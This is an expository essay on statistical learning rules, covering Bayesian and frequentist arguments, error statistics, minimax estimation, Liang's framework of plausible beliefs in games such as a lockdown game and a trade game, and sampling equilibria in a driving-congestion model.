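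Not everyone accepts the axioms. The choices people commonly make in Ellsberg's urn problem violate the sure-thing principle, and people who use sets of priors often deny that they must be able to rank every pair of options.

Neither argument settles which prior to use. In the tea-tasting example, priors of 1/3 and 1/100 for the lady's skill are equally coherent. Someone who is certain that half the marbles are red and never changes their mind is also coherent.

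Formulas for choosing a prior can also conflict with the likelihood principle. After the same six marbles, the probability that the next one is red under Jeffreys' prior is 0.21 if the plan was to draw six, and 0.15 if the plan was to stop at the first red. A Bayesian who uses this formula can't claim that stopping rules are irrelevant.

### Error rates as evidence

Neyman used error rates to choose between ways of acting. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, argue that error rates also help people judge what a particular data set shows. On their principle, data are strong evidence against a hypothesis only if a better fit would have been very probable had the hypothesis been true.

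They compare a test to a set of scales. If several reliable scales show no change in a person's weight, we can conclude that the person hasn't gained a noticeable amount. We can conclude this because the scales would have shown a gain this time, not just because we will rarely be wrong over a lifetime of weighing.

This also limits what we can conclude when a test doesn't reject a hypothesis. With six planned draws, the p-value of 0.109 is too high to reject a half-red bag. But if 30% of the marbles were red, the chance of a smaller p-value would be only 12%, since it would require drawing no red marbles. The test had little chance of detecting this difference, so the result is poor evidence that the bag is half red.

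Mayo and Cox use the same principle to decide when a search through data calls for a correction. Suppose a researcher tests 20 unrelated effects and reports only the smallest p-value, which is 0.05. If none of the effects is real, the chance of at least one p-value that small is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64,

so the report is weak evidence of a real effect. By contrast, suppose the police compare DNA from a crime scene with people in a database one at a time until they find a match. If false matches are very rare, they don't need the same correction, because each failed match rules someone out and strengthens the case against the person who does match.

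In *Error and Inference*, a review of a book edited by Mayo and Spanos, the statistician Christian Robert (2011) objects that the chance of detecting a false hypothesis depends on which alternative is true, so frequentists need a model of the alternatives just as Bayesians do. When the alternatives lie arbitrarily close to the hypothesis, no test can nearly always accept it when it is true and nearly always reject it when it is slightly false. Robert also considers an endless series of identical trials no more realistic than a degree of belief.

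Mayo and Cox partly avoid the second objection by asking which sizes of error a test could have detected, instead of whether it could detect any error. Their approach still depends on choosing which repetitions to count, and relevant subsets show that confidence intervals have the same difficulty.

### Checking the model

Some Bayesians also think that data should be able to count against the whole model, including the prior. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2011) argue that every model used in social science is false, so the posterior probability that a model is true isn't very useful. They recommend fitting a model by Bayesian methods, simulating data from it, and changing the model if the simulations differ from the real data in ways that matter.

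One example is a study of income and voting in the United States by Gelman and his colleagues. Their first model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that it fitted badly, so they let the effect vary between states. They then found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. This model also failed when they tried to include ethnic groups after the 2008 election, so they expanded it again. They never computed the probability that any of the models was true.

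The same check helps the person who believes that every bag is either half red or one-tenth red. After 30 reds in 100 draws, their posterior strongly favours the half-red bag. But a half-red bag produces 30 or fewer reds only about once in 25,000 samples, and a one-tenth-red bag produces 30 or more even less often. The check therefore suggests that both models are wrong, which the posterior cannot do because it divides all the probability between them.

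Lindley's paper analyses telepathy experiments reported by S. G. Soal and Frederick Bateman, in which a subject called Mrs Stewart made 9,410 correct guesses in 37,100 trials, when chance alone would give about 7,420. Starting from even odds, Lindley put the probability that she was only guessing at around 10⁻¹⁴⁰ and called the evidence for her powers "rather strong". His calculation compares chance with a different success rate and leaves out explanations such as fraud. In 1978 Betty Markwick published strong evidence that Soal had manipulated the records of earlier experiments with another subject. A frequentist test with the same model would have been just as misleading.

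Checking a model requires considering data it could have produced but didn't. This doesn't have to violate the likelihood principle, which, as Mayo notes, applies only once people have accepted a model. But an analyst who changes the model after seeing the data is no longer just updating their original prior, so the coherence arguments for Bayes' rule don't cover that change.

### Admissibility and minimax

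In the 1940s Abraham Wald compared statistical methods by the decisions they lead to. For each possible value of the unknown, a method has a risk, which is its average loss over repeated samples. A method is inadmissible if another method never has a higher risk and has a lower one for at least one value of the unknown. For example, if the risk is mean squared error, estimating the share of red marbles from only the first three of six draws is inadmissible. Using all six draws halves the error, unless all or none of the marbles are red, in which case both estimates are always right.

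Wald showed that, under fairly general conditions, every admissible method is either Bayesian for some prior or a limit of Bayesian methods. Conversely, if a prior has only one best method, that method is admissible. The observed frequency, for example, is the limit of Carnap's estimates as λ approaches 0. A frequentist who wants an admissible method will therefore use one that is Bayesian or close to it, but doesn't have to believe its prior.

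Admissibility rules out some methods that look perfectly reasonable. Suppose someone uses a scale with a standard error of 1 gram to measure how far each of ten objects is from its intended weight. The obvious estimates are the ten readings, whose squared errors add up to 10 on average. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that such estimates are inadmissible for three or more objects. He and Willard James later found that multiplying every reading by

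1 − 8/(sum of the squared readings)

gives a lower average total error whatever the true weights are. If every object has exactly its intended weight, the average total falls from 10 to 2. The estimate for an individual object can still get worse, so the improvement matters only to someone who cares about the total.

Some useless methods are admissible. For example, always guessing that half the marbles are red is admissible, because no other method does as well when half of them are red. So people need a further standard to choose among admissible methods.

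Wald's minimax standard selects the method with the smallest worst-case risk. For the share of red marbles and squared error, this is Carnap's estimate with λ = √n:

(k + √n/2)/(n + √n).

After n draws, the minimax rule has a mean squared error of 1/[4(√n + 1)²], whatever the true share of red marbles. For six draws, this is 0.021, compared with a worst case of 0.023 for Laplace's rule and 0.042 for the observed frequency. If one of the six marbles drawn is red, the minimax estimate of the share is 0.26.

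In large samples, the minimax estimate has a smaller advantage and can be much less accurate than the observed frequency. With 10,000 draws, it reduces the worst-case expected squared error by only about 2%. The observed frequency is more accurate unless the share is between about 43% and 57%, and when 5% of the marbles are red, its error is only a fifth of the minimax estimate's. The minimax choice also depends on how we measure loss. If we divide each squared error by θ(1 − θ), so that errors count for more when the share is near 0 or 1, the observed frequency becomes the minimax estimate.

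Minimax can also conflict with coherence. The estimate above comes from a prior worth √n imaginary marbles, so the prior changes with the planned sample size. Someone who recalculated the estimate for the new sample size after every draw would be changing their prior each time, and a bookmaker could exploit them in much the same way as someone who keeps adopting a new point estimate.

### Bayesian answers with frequentist guarantees

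Many statisticians want beliefs that come from Bayes' rule and intervals that have good coverage. With one unknown, a matching prior can nearly provide both. For a weight measured on a scale with normal error, a flat prior gives 95% credible intervals with exactly 95% coverage. B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers showed in 1963 that, in smooth problems with continuous data, Jeffreys' prior gives one-sided limits whose coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n.

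An exact match is impossible for the marbles. Six draws can give only seven possible numbers of reds, so the coverage of any ordinary interval jumps as the true share crosses the interval's limits.

Matching is harder still when there are many unknowns. If someone weighs 100 objects with the same scale and uses a flat prior for each object's difference from its intended weight, the interval for each object has exactly the right coverage. But the same prior can fail badly for the sum of the squared differences. If every object has its intended weight, that sum is 0, yet its posterior centres on about 200, with a standard deviation of about 24.

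The statistician Donald Rubin proposed a more flexible approach in 1984, which Gelman (2026) describes in *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*: people can use Bayesian methods to reach conclusions and frequentist methods to evaluate them. Roderick Little calls his similar position "calibrated Bayes". He recommends Bayesian inference within a model, but wants people to build and check the model with frequentist tools so that its intervals have good coverage in practice.

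This works well when someone can test a method under conditions that resemble its intended use. Gelman discusses a study by Martin Forster, Marco Novelli and Charlie Welch that applied four frequentist and two Bayesian designs to a clinical trial interrupted by the pandemic. All six led to the trial's conclusion about which treatment was better, but they differed on whether and when to restart recruitment, so they used different amounts of information to reach it.

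The evaluation still depends on which parameter values people choose to use. A model's credible intervals automatically have the right average coverage if the values are drawn from its own prior, so this test can't show whether the prior was sensible. Neyman's standard requires good coverage for every possible value, but Gelman thinks a Bayesian can ignore the worst case and test a range of realistic values instead. Two people who consider different values realistic can therefore disagree about whether the same method passes.

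A well-calibrated belief isn't necessarily useful. If half the marbles are red in one out of every ten bags a factory makes, someone who gives every bag a 10% probability of being half red is perfectly calibrated, even without looking at a marble.

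## How does the choice of rules fix the set of plausible beliefs?

None of the standards for judging learning rules singles out one best rule, so an analyst predicting what people will do usually has to allow for several. The rules the analyst allows, together with the data, determine which beliefs count as plausible. For the six marbles, maximum likelihood and Laplace's rule alone give two probabilities of red to consider. If the analyst instead allows any belief inside the 95% confidence interval, every probability from 0.004 to 0.64 is plausible.

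Predicting behaviour is harder than predicting beliefs, because what people do often depends on what they think others believe. Liang's framework addresses both problems by relaxing an assumption that economists often make about beliefs.

### The common prior assumption

Economists often assume that everyone starts from the same prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. Under this common prior assumption, people can disagree only if they have seen different data. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people share a prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that people with a common prior who keep telling each other their probabilities will eventually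 agree.

Near-certainty leads to a similar result. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) recounts a theorem of Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, which Zvika Neeman later refined. If people with a common prior have common p-belief in their probabilities for an event, those probabilities differ by at most 1 − p. If p is 0.95, they differ by at most five percentage points.

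In practice, people disagree openly and for a long time. Liang cites evidence of public disagreement about company earnings, the value of financial assets and future inflation. The assumption also rules out purely speculative trade, in which each side expects to gain at the other's expense.

Researchers have weakened the assumption in several ways. Some in mechanism design (the study of how to set rules and contracts for self-interested people) require only that people roughly agree on the relevant probabilities. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) aims to replace prior knowledge with data altogether. Liang keeps the data public and lets people interpret them differently.

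### From a class of rules to a set of beliefs

The framework starts with a class M of learning rules and a process that generates data. When a data set z arrives, each rule μ in M returns a belief μ(z), and the set of plausible beliefs is

B(z) = {μ(z) : μ is in M}.

Liang then assumes that everyone's belief about the unknown lies in B(z), that everyone is certain of this, that everyone is certain that everyone is certain of it, and so on. This assumption, called common certainty, limits how far people can disagree, but it doesn't specify who believes what.

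For example, suppose M contains only the mean and the median, and each person puts probability 1 on one of them. For the five house sales, the plausible beliefs are that the next house is worth $280,000 or that it is worth $240,000. Liang's assumption allows Ann to use the mean and Ben the median, with both aware of the difference. It also allows each of them to pick a rule at random, or Ann to be certain that Ben uses the mean when he really uses the median. But it doesn't allow Ann to suspect that Ben believes the house is worth $350,000.

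If the set of rules M consists of a single Bayesian rule, only one belief is plausible, everyone holds it, and everyone is certain that everyone else does. The common prior assumption is therefore a special case.

Liang developed the framework in drafts from 2016 to 2020, and Liang's 2024 Northwestern University CV still listed the paper as unpublished. Some formulas in the drafts' examples contain mistakes that affect the numbers below but not the main theorem.

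### How wide is the set?

Suppose n measurements of an unknown quantity have normal errors with a variance of 1. One analyst admits every normal prior with a variance of 1 and a mean between −1 and 1. By the earlier formula for normal priors, the posterior means then span a range of width 2/(n + 1). Another analyst admits every belief inside the 95% confidence interval, which has a width of 3.92/√n.

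| Measurements | Width of the range of posterior means | Width of the 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.92 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |

The range of posterior means shrinks much faster than the confidence interval because it measures only how much the priors still matter. The confidence interval reflects sampling error, which affects all the posteriors alike. With 100 measurements, x̄ typically misses the true value by about 0.1, and everyone in the first analyst's class misses it by nearly the same amount. The range of posterior means contains the true value at most 8% of the time. A narrow set of plausible beliefs therefore shows that people nearly agree, though they may all be wrong.

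The number of rules in a class is also a poor predictor of how widely their estimates spread. With 100 measurements, the mean and the median differ by about 0.06 on average, so a class containing only these two usually produces a wider spread than a class of infinitely many priors.

### Predicting actions

Liang connects beliefs to behaviour by asking which actions are rationalizable. An action is rationalizable for a person if it is a best reply to some expectation about what others will do, where those others also choose best replies to their own expectations, and so on. One way to find these actions is to cross out every action that is never a best reply, then every action that is a best reply only to actions already crossed out, and repeat until nothing changes.

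In Liang's lockdown example, two governors each choose a strong or a weak lockdown while a disease spreads at an unknown rate β. A governor who chooses a weak lockdown loses β, whatever the other does. A governor who chooses a strong one loses 1 if the other does too, but 1 + β if the other chooses a weak one, because the disease then spreads anyway.

If both governors are certain that β is 2, a strong lockdown is rationalizable because it gives a governor a loss of 1 when the other also chooses one, compared with 2 for a weak lockdown. If both are certain that β is 0.5, a strong lockdown is not rationalizable because a weak one gives a lower loss whatever the other governor does.

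Each governor's choice also depends on what they think the other believes. Suppose one governor is certain that β is 3, but also certain that the other believes it is 0.5. The first governor then expects the other to choose a weak lockdown. Given that, a strong lockdown would bring the first governor a loss of 4 and a weak one a loss of 3, so the first governor also chooses a weak one, despite believing that the disease is dangerous.

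The analyst's confidence set measures how safely the analyst can call an action rationalizable before seeing the data. It runs from

- the probability of getting data under which the action is rationalizable for every belief the framework permits, to
- the probability of getting data under which it is rationalizable for at least one.

Here "belief" includes a person's beliefs about other people's beliefs. The analyst's confidence set is not a confidence interval, despite its name. In an earlier draft, Liang called a prediction "robust" if it holds for every permitted belief and "plausible" if it holds for at least one.

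If the two probabilities are equal but lie between 0 and 1, the prediction depends only on which data turn up. If they differ, the prediction also depends on which beliefs people hold within the permitted range. A class with a single rule always gives equal probabilities.

A rationalizable action is one that a person might reasonably choose, but won't necessarily choose. In the lockdown game, a weak lockdown is always rationalizable, since it is the best reply to the other governor's weak lockdown at any growth rate. So even if the analyst is sure that a strong lockdown is rationalizable, the governors may both choose a weak one.

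### The lockdown game with real beliefs about noisy data

The governors estimate β from public case counts. On day t, the logarithm of the reported number of cases is βt plus a normal error with standard deviation σ. The least-squares estimate of β has a standard error of

σ/√(1² + 2² + … + n²)

after n days. Liang admits every belief that puts all its probability inside the 95% confidence interval. A strong lockdown is then rationalizable for every permitted belief if the whole interval is at or above 1, and for at least one if any part of it is.

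Suppose β is really 2, σ is 100, and there are 20 days of data. The squares add up to 2,870, so the standard error is 1.87 and the interval extends 3.66 on either side of the estimate. The whole interval lies above 1 if the estimate exceeds 4.66, which happens with probability 0.08. At least part of the interval lies above 1 if the estimate exceeds −2.66, which happens with probability 0.99. The analyst's confidence set therefore runs from 0.08 to 0.99.

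| Days of data | Both governors adopt the estimate | Any belief inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.04 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.08 to 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.54 to 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The middle column shows how much the choice of class matters. With 20 days of data, an analyst who is sure both governors adopt the least-squares estimate can give a single probability, 0.70. The figure would be the same if the governors were Bayesians with a flat prior, because their expected costs depend only on the mean of their beliefs about β. An analyst who allows any belief in the interval can say little more than that a strong lockdown might or might not be rationalizable.

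Liang's text gives the range from 0.08 to 0.99 for 100 days instead of 20. The formula in the paper's appendix doesn't reproduce this range either, because it omits a factor of n, which makes the standard error too large. With the correct standard error, 100 days are enough to make the prediction almost certain.

The noise in this example is also far too large for a real epidemic, because an error of 100 on a logarithmic scale multiplies or divides the case count by more than 10⁴³. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the counts would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.6, and two days of data would raise the lower end of the analyst's confidence set to 0.99.

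### The trade game

In Liang's other main example, a Seller owns a good that is worth either 0 or 1. The Seller can keep it or pay a cost to enter a market, where a Buyer may purchase it at a fixed price. Suppose the price is 0.5 and the cost is 0.1. Entering makes sense only if the Seller expects a sale and puts the probability that the good is worth 1 at 0.4 or less. Buying makes sense only if the Buyer puts that probability at 0.5 or more. If they have the same belief and both know it, they can't trade.

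The Buyer and Seller learn about the good from past goods. Each past good has one or more attributes, which are numbers between −1 and 1, and it is worth 1 if every attribute falls within a certain range. The Buyer and Seller don't know the ranges. Liang allows every prior over the possible ranges, including priors that assign probability 1 to particular ranges. Every attribute of the Seller's good equals 0.

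Suppose there is one attribute and its true range is −0.1 to 0.1, so the Seller's good is worth 1. If the past goods include a valuable one on each side of 0, any range that fits the data must contain 0, so everyone agrees that the Seller's good is valuable. If one side has no valuable goods, a range that excludes 0 also fits. One person can then be certain that the good is worth 1 and another that it is worth 0, and every probability in between is plausible too. The Seller will enter if they are certain that the good is worthless and that the Buyer thinks it is worth 1.

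A past good falls between −0.1 and 0 with probability 0.05, and between 0 and 0.1 with the same probability. The chance that n past goods leave at least one of these two stretches empty is

2(0.95)ⁿ − (0.9)ⁿ.

The upper end of the analyst's confidence set is 0.60 with 20 past goods, 0.15 with 50 and 0.01 with 100. The lower end is always 0, because the Buyer and Seller may both have been certain of the true range from the start, in which case they won't trade.

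### More attributes

With ten attributes and 20 past goods, Liang reports a range from 0 to 0.99. The conclusion is right, but the formula behind it works only for one attribute. Liang's 2016 draft uses the same formula in a similar example about farmers and a new kind of grain. The formula multiplies together the chances that the data settle the question for each attribute, as if the attributes could be checked separately. But a past good shows that 0 is within range on one attribute only if the good is valuable, which requires all its other attributes to be within range too.

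If N of the past goods are valuable, the chance that they lie on both sides of 0 for a given attribute is 1 − 2^(1 − N). With m attributes, the chance that they settle the question is therefore

(1 − 2^(1 − N))^m

when N is at least 1, and zero when N is 0. Averaging over the possible values of N gives the exact answer. With two attributes and 20 goods, the data leave the question open with probability 0.995, compared with 0.84 by Liang's formula. With ten attributes, only one good in ten billion is valuable, so 20 past goods will almost certainly include none, and the probability is practically 1.

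People in this example have almost certainly never seen a valuable good, so it looks less like a case of people interpreting rich data differently. But Liang's point doesn't depend on that, because more attributes give people more ways to explain the same data. If the ranges get wider as attributes are added, so that a tenth of all goods are always valuable, the probability that the question stays open after 20 past goods still rises from 0.60 with one attribute to 0.94 with ten.

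### When every rule learns but the class does not

In the trade game, the upper end of the analyst's confidence set falls to 0 as past goods accumulate, for any fixed number of attributes. It may seem enough for this that every rule in the class is consistent, but the class also has to learn at a common pace. Liang's condition, uniform convergence, requires

max over μ in M of distance(μ(z), limiting belief) → 0

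as the data grow, with probability 1. The distance measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one belief into the other. Any finite class of rules that all converge to the same belief satisfies the condition, because it has a slowest member. An infinite class may not have one.

Suppose the Buyer and Seller see a series of reports on whether the good is valuable. Each report is right with the same probability q, which is above 1/2. Different people may have any prior probability π that the good is valuable, and may be certain of any value of q above 1/2. If favourable reports outnumber unfavourable ones by d, a person's probability that the good is valuable is

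1/[1 + ((1 − π)/π) × ((1 − q)/q)^d].

After 75 favourable reports out of 100, someone who starts with a probability of 1/2 that the good is valuable, and thinks reports are right 75% of the time, is practically certain that it is. Someone who starts at 0.1 and thinks reports are right 50.1% of the time only reaches 0.12. After 7,500 favourable reports out of 10,000, the second person is practically certain too, but someone who starts at 0.1 and thinks reports are right 50.001% of the time only reaches 0.12.

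Every rule in this class eventually leads to the truth, but after any finite number of reports, some rule will have barely changed its user's beliefs. Whenever most of the reports are favourable, every probability between 0 and 1 is still plausible, so trade is plausible too. As reports accumulate, the analyst's confidence set approaches the whole range from 0 to 1, even though people with infinitely many reports would never trade. This is another case of belief inertia, and here it prevents the analyst from making a prediction.

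Limiting the class solves the problem. Suppose the price is 0.75, the entry cost is small, the good is valuable, and reports are right 75% of the time. The analyst admits only priors between 1/4 and 3/4, and values of q of at least 2/3. After an even number of reports, trade is plausible only if favourable and unfavourable reports are tied or the favourable ones lead by two. With a lead of four, even the most sceptical person puts the probability that the good is valuable at 0.84, which is above the price. The chance of a tie or a lead of two is 0.20 after ten reports and 0.04 after 20.

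Liang's 2018 draft gives a similar example in which two investors predict future demand for a product by fitting polynomial curves to past demand. If the class contains curves of every order, one of them will pass through all the past points and still predict negative demand, so the analyst can never predict investment. Setting a maximum order at least as high as the true one makes the forecasts converge, but a higher maximum requires more data. If the maximum is too low, the forecasts may never converge on the truth, but the analyst can still predict investment if all the admitted curves eventually forecast enough demand.

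### What Liang's theorem guarantees

Assuming uniform convergence, Liang proves two results about large samples that compare the real situation with a hypothetical one in which infinite data have led everyone to the same limiting belief.

- If an action is strictly rationalizable in the imaginary situation, both ends of the analyst's confidence set approach 1.
- If it is not rationalizable there, both ends approach 0.

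"Strictly" means that the action, and each of the actions by others that justify it, beats every alternative by a definite margin. In the lockdown game with β at 2, the margin is 1, because a joint strong lockdown brings a loss of 1 and a weak one brings a loss of 2. People can then be slightly wrong about β without changing their best reply.

The theorem doesn't cover actions that are barely rationalizable. If β is exactly 1, a governor is indifferent between the two lockdowns when the other governor chooses a strong one. The confidence interval then lies entirely above 1 in 2.5% of samples and entirely below it in another 2.5%. The analyst's confidence set runs from 0.025 to 0.975 however many days of data there are.

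The proof has to deal with beliefs about other people's beliefs as well as beliefs about β. In many games, a remote possibility that someone holds an extreme belief can change what everyone does, because one person may fear that another fears that a third holds it. Common certainty prevents this. If every plausible belief is within a small distance of the limit, and everyone is certain of that, then what people think others believe is also within that distance, and so on at every further level. Beliefs about beliefs therefore converge at least as fast as beliefs about β.

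This argument relies on the data being public. When data are private, each person may learn the truth without becoming confident that the others have. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that this can't happen if each observation has only finitely many possible values. With infinitely many, it can happen when each person's data give partial information about what the others have seen.

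### Small samples

Liang also gives bounds for samples of any size. In one version of the lockdown game, the governors see n direct measurements of β with a variance of 1. Each starts from a normal prior with a variance of 1 and a mean between −η and η, and adopts the posterior mean as their estimate. The lower end of the analyst's confidence set is then at least

1 − [√(2/(πn)) + (β + η)/(n + 1)]/(β − 1).

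A strong lockdown can fail to be rationalizable only if some estimate in the class is below 1, and so differs from the truth by more than β − 1. The probability that this happens is at most the average size of the largest error, divided by β − 1. The first term in the square brackets is the average sampling error, and the second accounts for the priors' influence on the estimates.

With β at 2, η at 1 and 100 measurements, the bound is 1 − 0.080 − 0.030, or 0.89. The exact probability is almost 1, because the prediction fails only if the measurements average less than 1.02, which is nearly ten standard deviations below the true value. With ten measurements, the bound is 0.47 and the exact probability is 0.99. The bound is too cautious to be a good estimate, but it shows that the analyst can be more confident when people have more data, when their priors are closer together, and when the action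 wins by a larger margin. If β is only 1.2, the bound after 100 measurements falls to 0.49 and the exact probability to 0.96.

For this game, it's easy to calculate the analyst's confidence set exactly for several classes. The table does so with β at 2.

| Class of rules | 5 measurements | 10 measurements | 20 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone adopts the sample mean | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
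| Posterior means, priors centred between −1 and 1 | 0.91 to 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Any belief inside the 95% interval | 0.61 to 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

After five measurements, the analyst's assumptions about how the governors learn strongly affect the lower end. After 20, they hardly affect this prediction, although the interval is still about nine times as wide as the range of posterior means.

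### Who decides which rules belong to the class?

The framework takes the class of rules as given. In the 2016 draft, Liang suggests that shared cultural experience or industry norms might determine it, and infers that the common prior assumption is less suitable for interactions across cultures, nations and industries. In the 2018 draft, Liang points to expert knowledge of a field, which may support a few competing theories even when there is no single accepted way to read the data.

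These suggestions are reasonable, but they leave the analyst a lot of freedom. Adding rules to a class can widen the analyst's confidence set but never narrow it, so an analyst can admit few rules to get a firm prediction, or many to show that anything might happen. In the grain example, farmers who consider only rectangles with sides parallel to the axes may all predict a high yield, even though a tilted rectangle that predicts a low yield would also fit the data.

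An analyst needs to know how accurate each rule is and also whether the rules tend to fail on the same data. In an example from Liang, the harvest will be good, but two farmers will plant the new grain only if both are confident of that. One admitted rule predicts a good harvest from 3/4 of data sets and the other from 1/4. If the first rule is right whenever the second is, both are right 1/4 of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 3/16 of the time. If each is right only when the other is wrong, they are never both right.

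People in the framework must also be certain that nobody uses a rule outside the class. Liang shows that common p-belief is enough if p is close enough to 1 and the possible payoffs are limited. How close p must be to 1 depends on the margin. A governor who is certain that β is 2 prefers a strong lockdown if the other governor is at least 50% likely to choose one too. If β is 1.1, that chance must be at least 91%, so even a small suspicion that the other governor uses a rule outside the class could change the decision.

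There are two further limits on what an analyst can conclude. To calculate their confidence set, they must assume a true value of the unknown, such as β = 2, which they may know no better than the governors do. They can repeat the calculation for several values, but the answers may differ widely. The framework also lets a rule that hardly anyone uses affect the result as much as a common one. In the trade game, the upper end comes from people who are completely certain of opposite things, so a figure of 0.99 is a poor guide to how often people would actually trade.

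### Limits to learning everything at once

Statistical learning theory, which studies what can be learned from samples, offers one way to judge whether a class is too large. Suppose someone wants to estimate the probabilities of many events at once from observed frequencies. For a continuous measurement such as weight, they can do this for all intervals, because with enough data the largest gap between any interval's observed frequency and its true probability will be small.

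Learners can't use observed frequencies to estimate the probabilities of all finite sets of values at once. After any number of weighings, the set containing exactly the observed weights has an observed frequency of 100% but a true probability of zero. The observed frequency of any set chosen in advance still converges to its true probability. As with the reports in the trade game, learners can learn about each part of the problem separately but not about all the parts together.

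The VC dimension is a common measure of how rich a family of sets is. It is the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every subset. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2 because they can pick out any subset of two points, but can't pick out the outer two of three points without including the middle one. The ranges in the trade game have a VC dimension of twice the number of attributes, or 20 with ten attributes. The family of all finite sets has an infinite VC dimension. Under standard conditions, it is possible to learn everything in a family at once only if its VC dimension is finite, and a higher dimension generally requires more data.

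*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defends a preference for simplicity on the grounds that people who want better guarantees have to express their assumptions as a simpler class of models. But these guarantees are relative to the class, so they don't show that the class contains the truth.

Two people can therefore simplify in different ways. *Decision Makers as Statisticians* (Al‐Najjar, 2009) studies people who use frequentist models to draw inferences that hold uniformly. It shows that different models can remain consistent with the evidence even when the data grow without limit. These people can hold different beliefs even if they use the same data and know each other's models. Al‐Najjar attributes their disagreement to the difficulty of learning about their environment, not to mistakes in reasoning.

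Liang's main theorem assumes that such lasting disagreement doesn't occur, but an extension allows a little of it if the action is better than the alternatives by a large enough margin. If the governors' beliefs about the growth rate stay spread between 1.5 and 2.5, a strong lockdown is rationalizable for both of them, whatever each thinks the other believes. If the beliefs stay spread between 0.5 and 2.5, a strong lockdown may not be rationalizable for at least one of them, and no amount of data will let the analyst rule that out.

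## How does the learning rule change what people do in markets and games?

In Liang's games, everyone studies the same public data about an outside fact, such as how fast a disease spreads. But people often need to learn about each other. Someone deciding whether to drive to work needs to know how many others will drive, and may only know what a few colleagues do. Salant and Cherry study such decisions. Each person sees a different small sample, and the resulting errors don't cancel out even in a large population, so the learning rule affects how many people drive.

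### Sampling from each other

Suppose the benefit of driving ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across a large population. If a share α of people drive, each driver loses α⁴ to congestion, so traffic flows well until most people drive. Each person asks k randomly chosen people whether they drive, uses a learning rule to form a belief about α, and drives if their benefit is at least as large as the loss they expect.

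A sampling equilibrium with statistical inference is a share that reproduces itself. If a share α of people drive and everyone samples from that population, a share α of them must again choose to drive. Because benefits range evenly from 0 to 1, 30% of the people who expect a cost of 0.3 stay off the road. In equilibrium, the share who don't drive therefore equals the average cost that people expect:

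1 − α = average expected cost.

The usual benchmark is a Nash equilibrium, in which each person does what is best for them given what the others really do. Everyone then expects a cost of α⁴, and solving 1 − α = α⁴ gives a share of α ≈ 0.72.

Suppose instead that each person asks one colleague and adopts the maximum likelihood estimate. Those who find a driver believe that everyone drives, expect a cost of 1 and stay off the road. Those who find a non-driver expect empty roads and drive. The share who drive then equals the share who don't, so α is 0.50. If each person asks two colleagues, those who find one driver and one non-driver expect a cost of (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. The equation becomes

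1 − α = 2α(1 − α) × 1/16 + α²,

which gives 0.60. People who start from Haldane's prior, a rule Salant and Cherry call Beta estimation, have a uniform belief about α after the same mixed sample. They expect a cost of 1/5, and α is 0.57.

For a Bayesian with a uniform prior who asks one colleague, finding a driver leads to an expected cost of 1/3, and finding a non-driver to one of 1/15. The equation is then

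1 − α = (1 − α)/15 + α/3,

and its solution is 14/19, or 0.74, which is above the Nash share.

| People asked | Maximum likelihood | Beta estimation | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A sample size of twelve is realistic in some settings. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) reports that this size best fit the results of Selten and Chmura's laboratory experiments on simple two-player games.

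### Why fewer people drive, and when they don't

Salant and Cherry prove that participation is below the Nash share whenever the cost is convex (it rises faster and faster) and the learning rule is unbiased, meaning that the mean of the belief always equals the observed frequency. Maximum likelihood and Beta estimation are both unbiased.

The proof shows in two steps why people expect a higher cost and so are less inclined to drive. Both steps use the fact that, with a convex cost, overestimating α raises the expected cost by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. First, people observe different frequencies, so their average estimated cost is higher than the true cost. If 72% of people drive and everyone asks one colleague, the true cost is 0.28 but the average expected cost is 0.72. Second, someone whose belief is spread around the observed frequency expects a higher cost than someone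 certain of that frequency.

A uniform prior pulls estimates towards 1/2. If 72% of people drive, Bayesians who ask one colleague estimate the share of drivers at 57% on average. They expect an average cost of 0.26, slightly below the true 0.28, so too many of them drive. The pull weakens as the sample grows. When they ask two colleagues, the share who drive is already just below the Nash share. It reaches a low of about 71% at five or six colleagues, then rises again.

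No proper prior gives unbiased estimates, so the theorem doesn't apply to Bayesians who start from one. Their participation can be above or below the Nash share. With Jeffreys' prior, which counts as one imaginary observation instead of two, 66% of people drive when each asks one colleague. People who are certain that half the population drives expect a cost of 1/16 whatever they hear, and 94% of them drive.

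Under an unbiased rule, participation rises with every extra observation if beliefs become less spread out as the sample grows and the expected cost remains a convex function of the observed frequency. At a given sample size, unbiased rules that produce more spread-out beliefs lead to less participation. Maximum likelihood produces the least spread-out and most overconfident beliefs of any unbiased rule, so it leads to behaviour closest to Nash equilibrium.

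The gap between the Nash share and the share that learning produces can be large. If the cost is αⁿ, the Nash share approaches 1 as n grows, but the share is always 1/2 when people ask one colleague and use an unbiased rule. With a concave cost, which rises more and more slowly, the effect reverses and more people take part than the Nash share. For a cost of √α, the Nash share is 0.38, while asking one colleague leads to a share of 0.50.

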